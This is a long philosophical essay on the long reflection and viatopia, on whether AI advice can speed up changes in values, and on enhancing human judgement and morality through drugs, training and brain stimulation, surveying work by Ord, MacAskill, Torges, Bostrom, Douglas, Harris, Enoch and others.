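Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, reports Ord's estimates of existential risk as 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for the twenty-first. At the twenty-first-century rate, the chance of disaster would pass 50 percent after about 380 years. At the twentieth-century rate it would take about 6,900 years, so even then disaster would be more likely than not during a reflection of 10,000 years. Ord therefore puts security before reflection.

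Of these numbers, only the loss of galaxies is well founded. The 10 and 20 percent are invented, and nobody knows how to estimate them. If reflection raised the share from 10 percent to only 11, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 9 percent. The formula also gives the worst outcome a value of zero, but a future full of suffering could have negative value. If a failed reflection led to a future as bad as a successful one is good, the break-even risk would fall from 50 percent to 25.

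p should include only the extra risk from waiting, since humanity would face some of the same dangers while spreading through the galaxy. But people on many planets would probably be harder to wipe out than people on one, so staying on Earth for 10,000 years could add a good deal of risk.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, raises a related problem for people whose main concern is preventing suffering. For them, it isn't enough that humanity survives so that wise descendants can decide later whether to settle space. A future run by careful, open-minded altruists is the least likely to contain vast suffering anyway. Gloor expects most of the suffering to come from futures where something goes wrong earlier and compassionate people never get control, and later reflection would not prevent it.

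And d leaves out the losses to people who live through the delay. Stocker points out that these would fall on about 500 generations, many of whom might benefit from technologies they had to postpone. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether people alive today should be caryatids, holding up a floor for others to dance on.

### Whether safety can come first

The three phases work only if humanity can become safe without first making the choices it means to reflect on, and Stocker doubts that it can. Ending the danger of nuclear war might take a global government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either would be as momentous a choice as any the reflection is supposed to consider. The participants MacAskill describes have also enhanced their intelligence, though whether people should do that is surely one of the main questions for the reflection.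 Stocker suggests that people might sustain the effort better if they lived long enough to see the end of it, but then they would already have settled the question of life extension.

He also has a subtler worry, that the people doing the reflecting may be biased. Suppose a society had become safe only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs. Its philosophers would have a strong motive to conclude that those AIs didn't matter, just as Aristotle had a motive to excuse slavery.

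Ord anticipates part of this. In passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord says that humanity need not finish the reflection before moving forward, but must be confident enough about the broad shape of its goal before taking "each bold and potentially irreversible action". He also says that people should explore urgent ethical questions alongside the work on safety. He admits a tension in protecting the future by locking in a commitment to protect it, and he prefers a commitment that, like a constitution, is very hard but not impossible to overturn.

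These replies make the proposal more reasonable, but they also turn it into a rule for each large decision, including those made on the way to safety, and such a rule doesn't need a separate period of history. The EA Forum entry reports a similar conclusion, that reducing risk and keeping options open trade off against each other throughout. A world government, for example, might lower the risk of war but raise the risk of permanent tyranny, and "safety first" doesn't specify how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other.

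### Enforcing it and ending it

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in 2021. He pointed out that great changes usually come from millions of people making small choices that happen to go the same way, rather than from a single decision, and that within a few decades the result is too hard to reverse. Suburbs built around the car, for example, spread without anyone voting for them. While preventing a nuclear war means watching a few governments and laboratories, preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries would mean watching nearly everyone. Hanson thinks that whatever did this would deserve the name "world government".

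A defender can reply that the reflection has to rule out only what is irreversible even in principle, and can let the suburbs spread. Ord guesses that security needs only a minimum of binding international rules. The difficulty is deciding what counts as irreversible. If a change is reversible no matter how hard it would be to undo, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible, and the reflection would forbid almost nothing. If a change is reversible only when people could realistically undo it, Hanson's point stands.

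Stocker adds that individual groups would have reason to leave the reflection early, because whoever settles the galaxy first may get most of it. He thinks that once everyone knew this, they would all expect the reflection to fail, which would make leaving even more attractive.

The reflection could last, but it would be fragile. Suppose a group expects a payoff of 10 if the reflection runs its course, 4 if it breaks out first, and nothing if another group does. It should wait as long as it thinks the reflection has more than a 40 percent chance of lasting. If every group is confident of that, they all wait, and their confidence is justified. If they start to doubt each other, they all try to break out first, as depositors rush to withdraw their money in a bank run. The reflection would have to survive every such panic to run its course.

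Hanson also fears the opposite, that the reflection would never end. People who grew up in a static world of discussion would come to see it as normal, and many would think it ideal. Some defenders reply that humans can cope with a static world, because most societies in history changed very slowly. But this makes Hanson's fear more plausible, because people who adapt easily to such a world will have little reason to end it.

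The rules for ending the long reflection matter a lot. If humanity needs near-unanimous agreement to stop reflecting and act, a small group that likes things as they are can prolong the reflection forever. If it needs near-unanimous agreement to continue, a small group that wants to settle space can end the reflection whenever it likes. Ord suggests requiring a large supermajority for the most dangerous options, such as deliberately causing human extinction. This seems sensible for extinction, where doing nothing is obviously the better default, but it is less helpful for settling space, because some people think waiting would be a mistake.

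### Whether people would learn anything

Another objection is that people would get worse at thinking if their society stopped growing and competing. Engineers discover that a theory is bad when a bridge collapses, and firms that misjudge their customers lose money, but a philosopher can be wrong for an entire career without getting this kind of feedback. In a society without growth, one group can get richer only at another's expense, so people use moral arguments to fight over resources. The ideas that spread might then be the ones that flatter people or punish dissent. Stocker similarly doubts that philosophy improves in isolation. Thucydides, for example, wanted to write something for all time, but he wrote about a war he had lived through.

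Anderson's account of abolition partly supports this objection, since in it others learned things from the revolts of enslaved people that they had not learned from debate. A society that had already solved its urgent problems would have fewer people in a position to teach such a lesson, or desperate enough to try.

MacAskill had a partial answer in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His version includes many societies living by different values, with people moving fairly freely between them. If people keep leaving one society for another, that is some evidence that the second is better for them. It isn't conclusive, because a society can be pleasant while depending on its neighbours. A childless society that took in adults raised elsewhere might attract many migrants, but not every society could work that way. MacAskill also wants to stop any single culture from becoming able to conquer the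 rest, perhaps by capping the population of each country. But if the most attractive country has to turn people away, migration is weaker evidence of where people want to live.

Ord answers that progress in most areas would continue. Whether it could depends on how long the reflection lasts. An economy growing at 1 percent a year becomes about 20 times larger in 300 years, which is imaginable on one planet, but about 10⁴³ times larger in 10,000 years, which is not. So the damage from stagnation, if it is real, is an objection to a very long reflection and has much less force against one lasting a few centuries.

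### From one long pause to many short ones

In recent years MacAskill has stopped insisting that the reflection be long. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill 2026) proposes a broader goal called viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

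In a footnote, he defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The people in the example above could expect 20 percent of the attainable value after reflecting, so their society would still fall well short of a viatopia.

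MacAskill contrasts viatopia with designing a utopia, which people have always done badly, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which doesn't tell us what to do when AI raises many huge problems at once. He lists things a society could use whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions for steering well, including keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments win in the long run. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

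One commenter, David Mathers, asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The teenager example is a partial answer, since we often do know what keeps options open. But another commenter, Wei Dai, objected that people disagree about which arguments *are* better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well. He thinks a solution would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. MacAskill lists what the debates should achieve but not how to tell when they have achieved it.

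Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes how a society might get there without agreeing to a long pause in advance. Suppose AI is about to start improving very quickly, and the leading country stops development for a month. Its leaders may then see that they need another month, and then a few more. Or the leading country could invite every other country to a convention with one month to write a constitution for the new world. The delegates might agree only on a temporary constitution and meet again after a year. Each time people decide how long to wait, they have better information and better AI advice than before.

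Extending the pause gradually avoids several of the earlier objections. Nobody has to bind 500 generations, and the leading country could begin on its own. But it can safely pause alone only while it stays in the lead. If its nearest rival is three months behind, it can pause for one month and perhaps two more, and after that it needs the rival's cooperation. So the gradual approach makes a pause easier to start, but the two countries still have to complete the hard negotiation, in this case within three months.

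The same process can go badly wrong, in what Forethought calls lock-in escape velocity. The leaders of a world government might make themselves secure for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure 40 more. They would never need a plan for lasting more than one further term. If they have a 10 percent chance of losing power in each term, however long it is, they have about a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten terms, which add up to 10,230 years. If they also learn from experience and halve the chance of losing power with each new term, they have about an 81 percent chance of ruling forever.

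Extending a pause for reflection looks uncomfortably similar, from outside, to entrenching power. In both cases, whoever holds power announces that the present arrangements must last a little longer. Leaders who sincerely extend the pause may also be entrenching themselves, whether they mean to or not. A temporary constitution that expires unless the delegates renew it gives some protection, because opponents don't have to win a vote to end it. It gives much less if the people in power choose the delegates.

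### Learning and becoming

Forethought leaves open whether the reflection would take thousands of years or "just months". MacAskill's 2026 essay also suggests that it might not take long, because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, could do so much thinking so quickly. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that AI will eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they could have made alone in 1,000. Stocker considered an extreme version in 2020. By one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10³⁶ mental operations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second, so it could repeat all human thought to date in a millionth of a second.

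In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) argues that this confuses two kinds of reflection, learning and becoming. Learning means forming more accurate factual beliefs, and AI can speed it up enormously. Becoming means changing what one values and how one makes decisions. Torges thinks AI can't speed this up much, because becoming takes engagement, experience and practice on the scale of a human life.

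Suppose an AI scans Torges's brain, runs a vast number of simulations, and tells him that if he reflected for longer he would come to value maximising a particular crystalline structure. He doesn't value it now, and hearing the prediction doesn't change that. Carlsmith's example of galaxy Joe and the mirrors raises the same problem. It also arises with less exotic predictions. If the AI told Torges that a more whole version of himself would give up his thirst for revenge, he could believe it and still want revenge. He would change by going through the process of becoming that person, which he hasn't done.

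He could let the AI act for him. But then he would have to choose between an AI that serves his present values, one that serves the values he would come to have, and one that follows the moral facts whether he likes them or not, and he can't settle that choice by prediction. Torges says that value realists face this problem too, because a person can learn a moral truth and have no motive to act on it. Torges thinks an AI can help at most as a mentor or a friend does. MacAskill took a similar view in 2018. He wanted AIs to supply arguments and new moral experiences, but thought it reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it.

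The case for a reflection lasting months is strongest where people agree about the ends. When somebody tells Lonnie to drink clear fluids, he can take the advice at once because he already wants to feel better. Similarly, people who want their descendants to flourish could accept an AI's advice about which laws or technologies would achieve that, without following its reasoning. Much moral disagreement may be about means in this way. But when the advice is about final aims, people who defer to it are working towards something they don't care about, on the word of an adviser whose values they can't easily check.

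Forethought partly concedes this. It thinks reflection might take thousands of years because decision-makers may want to go through it themselves instead of deferring to AI advisers. Much of the disagreement about length is therefore about deference. Someone who uses reflection as evidence, and trusts the AI as they would trust a good doctor, can finish in months. But someone who thinks their good depends on the values they actually hold has to wait until they have come to hold the values that reflection leads to.

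Still, becoming may not always take so long. People sometimes change what they care about in an afternoon, after a birth or a religious conversion, though these cases don't show how long it takes to acquire a new final aim and keep it. None of the deliberation studies tried to find out. People may also one day run as software and live through a century in a year, which would speed up both becoming and learning. But the long reflection was meant to come before steps like turning oneself into software.

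If Torges is right, the reflection would need to last decades, or perhaps a few generations, rather than 10,000 years. Humanity could therefore begin it while much less safe. Even at Ord's rate of 1 in 6 per century, a fifty-year reflection would carry a risk of about 9 percent. That risk would be well worth taking if reflection raised the expected share of attainable value from 10 percent to 20 percent. If it raised the share only to 11 percent, the risk would almost exactly cancel out the gain.

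## Changing one's own values through enhancement

Torges's AI could tell him that a more whole version of himself would have given up revenge, but hearing this didn't make him less vengeful. A drug or a brain implant might. Enhancement usually means using medicine or technology to alter people who aren't ill. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* range from steroids for athletes to genetic changes that would make people more peaceable and generous. Brandt and Railton mostly had to imagine their procedures, whereas enhancement would carry out part of one on a real person, who would then have to live with the result.

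### Three kinds of intervention

An intervention may improve a person's judgement by giving them a better memory or clearer reasoning. It may help them act on values they already have. Or it may change those values, for example by making the person care more about strangers or less about success.

Some students already try to think better by taking modafinil, a narcolepsy drug. In a 2010 review, Dimitris Repantis and colleagues found that it improves attention in rested people and helps sleep-deprived people stay awake and think. The gains are small. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Carl Roberts and colleagues estimated that modafinil improved healthy adults' test scores by 0.12 standard deviations overall, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21. Those gains would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th and 58th, respectively. Repantis and colleagues also found signs that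 people who keep taking modafinil to go without sleep become overconfident about how well they are thinking, which would be a problem for someone judging which values to adopt.

In an experiment published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a way to help smokers in the Philippines act on their existing values. They offered some of the smokers a savings account that required a urine test for nicotine after six months. Anyone who failed the test lost the money to charity. Only 11 percent of those who got the offer opened an account, but the whole group was 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test. If the account affected only the people who opened one, it made them about 27 points more likely to pass. The account made giving in more expensive without giving them a new reason to think smoking was bad. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion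 Modulation* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Douglas describes a similar strategy that uses embarrassment as the penalty. A man who keeps cheating on his partners tells his friends that he has given up a certain bar, so that he will be embarrassed if they see him there.

In a 2013 study of 41 people, Helen Weng and colleagues tried to change how much people care about others. About half of them spent 30 minutes a day for two weeks picturing people who were suffering, including strangers and people they found difficult, and wishing them well. The others practised reinterpreting upsetting events. Afterwards, everyone watched one player treat another unfairly in a money game, and could spend their own money to make the first player compensate the second. The compassion group spent $1.14 on average and the others $0.62. Money is a better measure here than a questionnaire because, as *Can Text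 Messages Increase Empathy and Prosocial Behavior?* points out, people like to look good when they rate their own empathy. But the study was small, and it doesn't show that the change lasted.

In 2014, Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys described a patient in the Netherlands, a man of about sixty whose doctors had put electrodes in his brain to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months later he developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whom he had never listened to much. Whenever the battery ran down, he went back to the Rolling Stones and Dutch songs. This is only one patient, and musical taste is a minor value, but he liked Cash's songs for their own sake, and his liking for them depended on whether the electrodes were on.

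These interventions overlap. A woman with a better memory might come to love a subject she could never follow before. Compassion training also involves vivid attention to other people's suffering, which Brandt would count as taking in facts. The distinction still matters because people whose values have changed will judge the change by their new values, which makes their later approval hard to interpret.

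### What people are willing to alter

People seem more comfortable altering their abilities than their character. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Riis, Simmons and Goodwin ran four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to enhance their own traits. People also rated how fundamental nineteen traits are to a person's identity. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), they rated reflexes as least fundamental, followed by rote memory and wakefulness, and the most fundamental were self-confidence, empathy and, at the top, kindness. The more fundamental the trait, the less willing people were to take a pill for it, and Douglas notes that they were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. The concern they cited most was authenticity.

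The economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, summarised this as showing that few people want to improve their empathy. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) objected that the study doesn't show this. The objection seems right, since someone can refuse a kindness pill and still hope to become kinder by practice. One of Hanson's readers suggested that wanting the pill means admitting you aren't already kind enough.

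There is some evidence that the method of enhancement affects people's attitudes. *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally* describes a survey in which Americans read about a programme that used either a pill or a video game to increase a 13-year-old bully's empathy. The 293 respondents were significantly less supportive of the pill, according to *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*. But dislike of medical methods can't fully explain why people are more reluctant to enhance some traits than others, because Riis and colleagues offered pills for every trait. A brain-stimulation researcher quoted in *Researchers’ Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement* made a similar distinction between traits, and was "more okay with cognitive enhancements than changing who someone is".

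The closest thing to a replication is a preregistered survey of 894 people by Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018), in *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*. They asked how likely people would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, to use an imaginary brain stimulator with no side effects. It could alter eight of the most fundamental traits from the earlier study and eight of the least fundamental. About half the sample answered for themselves and the rest for other people. Overall, whether a trait was fundamental made no difference, and Medaglia and colleagues concluded that the earlier reluctance hadn't carried over from pills to brain stimulation.

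However, that average combines two opposite effects. People answering for others were about 0.18 of a point more willing to alter fundamental traits than other traits, while Medaglia and colleagues' estimates imply that people answering for themselves were about 0.17 of a point less willing. The second figure is the fair comparison with Riis and colleagues' result, because they had asked people about their own traits. The two results are in the same direction, but a difference of 0.17 is very small on a five-point scale.

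The reluctance is also easy to remove. When Riis and colleagues wrote advertising slogans saying that a drug would enable a person's fundamental self, rather than enhance it, people no longer preferred to alter less fundamental traits. This fits with research on the true self. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two studies in which people thought that morally good behaviour reflects who someone really is. Someone with this view could see a kindness pill as either interfering with the self or releasing it. This raises the same problem as Joe's cafeteria for anyone trying to work out people's corrected preferences. The drug is the same under both slogans, so it is hard to say which answer is mistaken.

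### Values that no human brain can appreciate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that if people stay as they are, they may miss out on things they already value. His essay *Transhumanist Values* (2003) defends transhumanism, the view that people should be able to use technology to go beyond present human limits, and it relies on Lewis's theory of value. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Something is a value for a person if they would want to want it, given perfect acquaintance with it and the clearest possible thinking.
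2. Some ways of living may require senses, memory or intelligence that no human has, so no human can be perfectly acquainted with them.
3. If people could be acquainted with them, they might want to want them.
4. So these ways of living may contain things that are values for people now.

Bostrom concludes that exploring these ways of living wouldn't mean abandoning human values, because some human ideals may lie beyond what human brains can reach. He claims only that such values may exist, which is hard to deny on Lewis's theory.

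The inference depends on the constitutive use, which allows something to be a value for people who can't yet understand it. On the evidential use, we still have to ask whether the enhancement made people more perceptive or just different. Value realists can believe in undiscovered goods without Lewis's theory, but they can't use it to show that those goods are already rooted in what people are like.

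Even on the constitutive use, the argument has a gap. Lewis wrote of the fullest *possible* imaginative acquaintance, and if that means possible for people like us, it excludes ways of living beyond human imagination. It is also unclear whose dispositions count. In a 1997 paper on dispositions, Lewis held, roughly, that a thing is disposed to respond in some way only if it would do so while keeping the property responsible for the response. A wooden plank isn't fragile just because it would shatter if somebody turned it into glass first. Similarly, if people would want some posthuman way of life only after acquiring different concerns, that doesn't show much about their present dispositions.

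This suggests that Bostrom's argument works best for interventions that improve a person's ability to judge what is valuable. Suppose a man who has never had a sense of smell gets one, and loves the smell of rain. We would naturally say that he was always the sort of person who would love it. The argument works much less well if the operation has to make him care about new things, and a person may need that sort of operation to value galaxy Joe's patterns of light.

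In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond current human limits, though he accepts more modest improvements. He thinks that humans and posthumans might each be right about what is worth valuing for beings like themselves. He therefore worries that someone who became posthuman could be cut off from things they now rightly value, such as the ways humans live together and love each other.

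A woman who plays chess with her father every Sunday might, after radical enhancement, be able to see by his third move how the game will end. She could still visit him and let him win, but they could no longer have a real contest. She might stop missing it, but Agar argues that this wouldn't make up for the loss, because she was right to value the games.

The woman's case may differ from growing up, which also cuts people off from things they loved, though few adults regret losing interest in their toys. Most children want to grow up, and they join the adults who are already around them. The woman might not want to change in this way, and she might leave everyone she knows behind. Agar and Bostrom can also both be right. On Lewis's theory, the Sunday games and the posthuman way of life could both be values for her now, and she would then have to weigh a good she knows well against one that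 nobody can describe to her.

### The reversal test

Some opposition to enhancement may come from status quo bias, a preference for the way things are just because they are that way. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect this bias and applies the method to intelligence.

If someone says that making everyone slightly more intelligent would have bad consequences overall, we can ask her whether making everyone slightly *less* intelligent would be good. If she says that this would be bad too, she is committed to thinking that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. That would be quite a coincidence, so she should be able to give a reason for believing it.

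A little calculus shows why. Let W(q) be how well things go when average intelligence is q, and let h be a small change. Then

> W(q + h) − W(q) ≈ h × W′(q)

W′(q) is the slope of W at q. Unless the slope is zero, a small change in one direction makes things better. Small changes in both directions can make things worse only if q is at a peak. Bostrom and Ord, quoted in the LessWrong entry *reversal test*, argue that "only a tiny subset" of the possible levels can be peaks.

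Someone who opposes changing a trait in either direction may have a good reason. Doorways and cars suit people of average height, so making everyone 30 centimetres taller or shorter would be a nuisance. Bostrom and Ord consider such transition costs, along with the chance that evolution has already found a good level and the risk of unexpected harm. To separate these reasons from bias, they add a second test. In it, a chemical has got into the water supply and will slowly make everyone less intelligent, but scientists can cancel the effect with a gene therapy that raises intelligence. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than before. If nobody would want to reverse the therapy then, it is hard to see what was so good about the original level. Bostrom and Ord conclude that, once status quo bias is removed,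 the case for cognitive enhancement based on its consequences is very strong.

The test works much less well when the trait is a value. Suppose a woman gives 60 percent of her spare money to her family and 40 percent to strangers, because that is how much she cares about each. If s is the share that goes to her family, her present values might score each way of dividing the money as

> 0.6 × ln(s) + 0.4 × ln(1 − s)

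Her actual choice, s = 0.6, scores −0.673. A pill that weakened her attachment to her family, so that she gave them 50 percent, would lower the score to −0.693, and one that strengthened it, so that she gave them 70 percent, would lower it to −0.696. She therefore thinks both pills would make things worse, and under the reversal test she looks biased. But she is scoring the results by her present values, so the choice those values lead to is bound to score highest. A miser who gives strangers nothing would be just as satisfied with his own values, for the same reason.

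The test still has some force when people judge the results by something other than the value in question. For example, people who care about reducing suffering can ask whether it would go down if everyone had more empathy. If they think that both more and less empathy would be bad, they owe an explanation, though they may have one. *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* allows that increasing empathy with drugs such as oxytocin could be desirable if the good people did as a result outweighed their discomfort. But empathy comes more easily towards some people than others, and no drug would remove the need to think about who else deserves it.

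If the woman also wishes she cared more about strangers, she already has a reason to consider the first pill. On Lewis's theory, this wish would determine what is a value for her if it survived full acquaintance. Other values don't come in degrees. A Hindu who refuses to become a Muslim isn't claiming that her religion is the best point on some scale.

### Making people morally better

Most of the debate about deliberately altering values has concerned moral enhancement. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the most urgent case for it in 2008, which *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) quotes before attacking. They claim that it is much easier to do great harm than equally great good, that science is making it possible for small groups or even one person to kill millions, and that in a population of billions, somebody will want to. They add that cognitive enhancement would increase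 the danger by speeding up science. They conclude that if safe and effective moral enhancement ever exists, it should be compulsory.

Some invented numbers show why they want everyone to take it. Suppose anyone could build such a weapon, and one person in a billion would use it. Among 8 billion people, the chance that at least one would use it is over 99.9 percent. If moral enhancement made people ten times less likely to use the weapon, the chance would still be 55 percent. If it made them a hundred times less likely, the chance would be about 8 percent. A voluntary programme could easily achieve nothing, because people who want to kill millions are unlikely to sign up.

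Harris denies that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people within minutes, and that hardly anyone gets to save 32 lives that fast. Harris answers with Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped overpower a bomber on a plane carrying 290 people. This isn't a very good counterexample, since Schuringa could save those people only because somebody else had put them in danger, whereas a killer can make his own opportunity. Harris is more convincing when he turns to other dangers. Incompetence, an asteroid or a new disease could also cause a catastrophe, and better motives would do little to stop them. Holding back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready would delay the science that might help, and people would die in the meantime.

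In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) defends the more modest claim that people may sometimes choose to improve their own motives by biomedical means. Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, so he looks for emotions that interfere with all the plausible candidates, such as aversion to certain racial groups and impulses to violent aggression. Reducing these emotions could help both people who think morality is about sympathy and people who think it is about reasoning. In his later paper, he imagines James, a judge who grew up among racists and knows that he still tends to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants. James could take a drug to reduce this bias.

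Something like this drug may exist. In 2012, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a heart drug that also dampens emotional arousal. On a test of how quickly people link racial groups with good and bad words, the volunteers who took propranolol didn't show the usual bias, though the drug made no difference to their stated attitudes to race. It isn't clear that this would help the defendants in James's court. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues reviewed 492 studies that tried to change people's scores on tests of this kind, and found no sign that changing the scores changed behaviour.

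Douglas compares taking a drug with self-education. If it would be good for someone to overcome a racial aversion by reflecting on it, the same reasons seem to favour a pill that has the same effect. The philosopher Michael Sandel thinks that enhancement shows too little acceptance of what we have been given, but Douglas replies that people shouldn't accept bad motives. He gives a similar answer to the survey respondents' worry about identity, arguing that even if an aversion is central to someone's personality, that is no reason to keep it unless it has some value.

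He also considers whether one person's better motives could make someone else behave worse. Two fishermen, Jack and Jim, have agreed to limit their catches. Jim is selfish, and he can observe Jack's motives but not his catch. If Jim knows that Jack will overfish, he does best by keeping to the limit, for a payoff of 5 instead of 1. If he knows that Jack will keep to the limit, he does best by overfishing, for a payoff of 11 instead of 10. So Jim would start to cheat if Jack became honest. Douglas shows that slightly different payoffs reverse the effect, so this isn't a general objection.

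Harris's best-known objection is that being good is an achievement only for someone who was free to do wrong. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and writes that "There is no virtue in doing what you must." If a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, the people who took it would behave well but deserve no credit.

Douglas replies first that weakening an emotion needn't remove any options. After taking the drug, James can still recommend an unfair sentence, and he will find it easier to do what he thinks is right. Douglas's second reply is that the freedom to do wrong can matter less than the harm it causes. A bystander who stops a murder takes away some of the murderer's freedom, and nobody thinks she should have respected it. The first reply seems right for James, but it wouldn't cover a pill that gave people an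 overpowering urge to donate to charity, and Douglas concedes that such a pill might restrict their freedom. The objection is also stronger against Persson and Savulescu, because they would make the treatment compulsory.

James is also an easy case because he already thinks his aversion is wrong, so the drug would improve his judgement and help him act on values he has. A contented bigot, however, might approve of his aversion after careful reflection, and the drug would then be an enhancement only by a moral standard outside his own preferences. Harris thinks that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct without a drug. Where he is right, the bigot's corrected preferences may be better than his actual ones. But Douglas cites evidence that racial aversion can be strong in people who hold few racial stereotypes, and learning more facts might not change how they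 feel.

People can also be wrong about which motives are better. Harris points out that morality may depend on some strong aversions, such as the aversion people feel towards someone who tortures their loved ones, and he doubts that any drug could pick out only the bad ones. Douglas agrees that this is a serious worry and strengthens it with the example of Heinrich Himmler, who believed that morality required killing the Jews and would have seen the suppression of sympathy for them as a moral improvement. He also notes that in 1969 the physiologist José Delgado hoped electrical stimulation of the brain would make people less cruel. Within months, other scientists were proposing to use it against civil rights riots, and doctors later used such techniques to try to "cure" homosexuality. Temporary treatments are safer in this respect, because people can decide whether to repeat them once their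 old values return.

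## Which procedure counts, in what order, and when to stop

Himmler would have welcomed a treatment that suppressed his sympathy, and nearly everyone would say that he had picked the wrong treatment. Someone who treats idealised preferences as evidence of what is valuable can say that the treatment would lead him away from it. Someone who treats them as constituting what is valuable needs some other reason to prefer one procedure to another. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argues that people who take this second view don't have a good reason to correct preferences at all.

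### Why correct preferences at all

Enoch compared correcting desires to charging a watch, which would be pointless if the watch determined the time. He considers several answers, which Sobel sets out. One is that corrected desires give more sensible verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many different theories could give the same verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Lewis pointed out that people already correct their desires. When they aren't sure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to find out.

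A subjectivist could accept that ordinary practice rests on this mistake and offer a replacement that drops the mistake but keeps most of the practice. Enoch admits that his argument doesn't defeat this move. This is a large admission because, as Sobel notes, Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Williams all offered their theories as roughly this kind of replacement.

Sobel's own answer, drawn from the ice cream example, is that a desire based on a false impression isn't really a desire for the option itself. This works well for his example of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. It works less well for someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any, because they have no mistaken desire to correct. Sobel has to add that the desires people would form if they knew more can belong to them as much as the ones they have now.

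Enoch thinks that subjectivists should count actual desires by default, since their view is attractive because it ties people's good to what they are like. Sobel replies that other desires can do this too. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to avoid asking for fear of forming a desire that isn't really their own. People also feel alienated from some of their actual desires, and Enoch's default would count those too.

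Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again starts from the point that these theorists usually privilege some of our responses over others. Sobel can fairly say that accuracy isn't an extra standard, because a theory about people getting what they want has to settle what they want. But this defends only the corrections that improve accuracy. It doesn't justify privileging a kind person's desires over a cruel person's, because a kind person's desire for ice cream is no more accurate.

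In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen also thinks Sobel's reply is too narrow, because it leaves out moral and aesthetic value. He takes his own answer from David Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on every passing desire end up with ill health, garish wallpaper and broken marriages, which they don't want. They correct their responses to avoid these results, and they can do so without believing in independent values.

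Different problems call for different corrections. People keep quarrelling when they follow their self-love and their sympathy for those close to them, so in moral matters they defer to an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator. To escape boredom they defer to an experienced and unprejudiced critic, and to avoid harming themselves they imagine a well-informed adviser. In Kauppinen's example, the pop star Lady Giga dresses brilliantly and is mean to her assistants. The critic would endorse admiring her and the spectator wouldn't, but both can be right because they solve different problems.

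This is a better answer to Enoch than Sobel's for conditions like impartiality. It also suggests stopping when the trouble goes away. But something counts as trouble only if people already want to avoid it, so their uncorrected desires determine which corrections they need. Slavery was terrible for enslaved people long before slaveholders felt it as a problem of their own. Kauppinen can say that an impartial spectator would have condemned it, but on this account a slaveholder who got on well with everyone he cared about had little reason to consult one.

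Dorsey argues that both sides overlook the different roles idealising can play in a subjectivist theory. It could replace a person's wants with better ones, or it could help establish which of their conflicting wants express what they value. Dorsey thinks that subjectivism itself requires idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right, Enoch is wrong to treat actual desires as the default, but the usual procedures, such as full information, would still need their own defence.

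### Three ways to pick a procedure

If some correction is justified, how could a subjectivist pick out the right one? Carlsmith begins with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" into a slot in its machinery. They could make Clippy far better informed and then check that the slot still held the same words. People have no such slot, only a jumble of wants, habits and intuitions that the correction procedure has to turn into a ranking. So a subjectivist can't reject a procedure for changing the person's true values, because those values are whatever the right procedure produces. The subjectivist needs some other reason to rule out a blow to the head, which also produces values.

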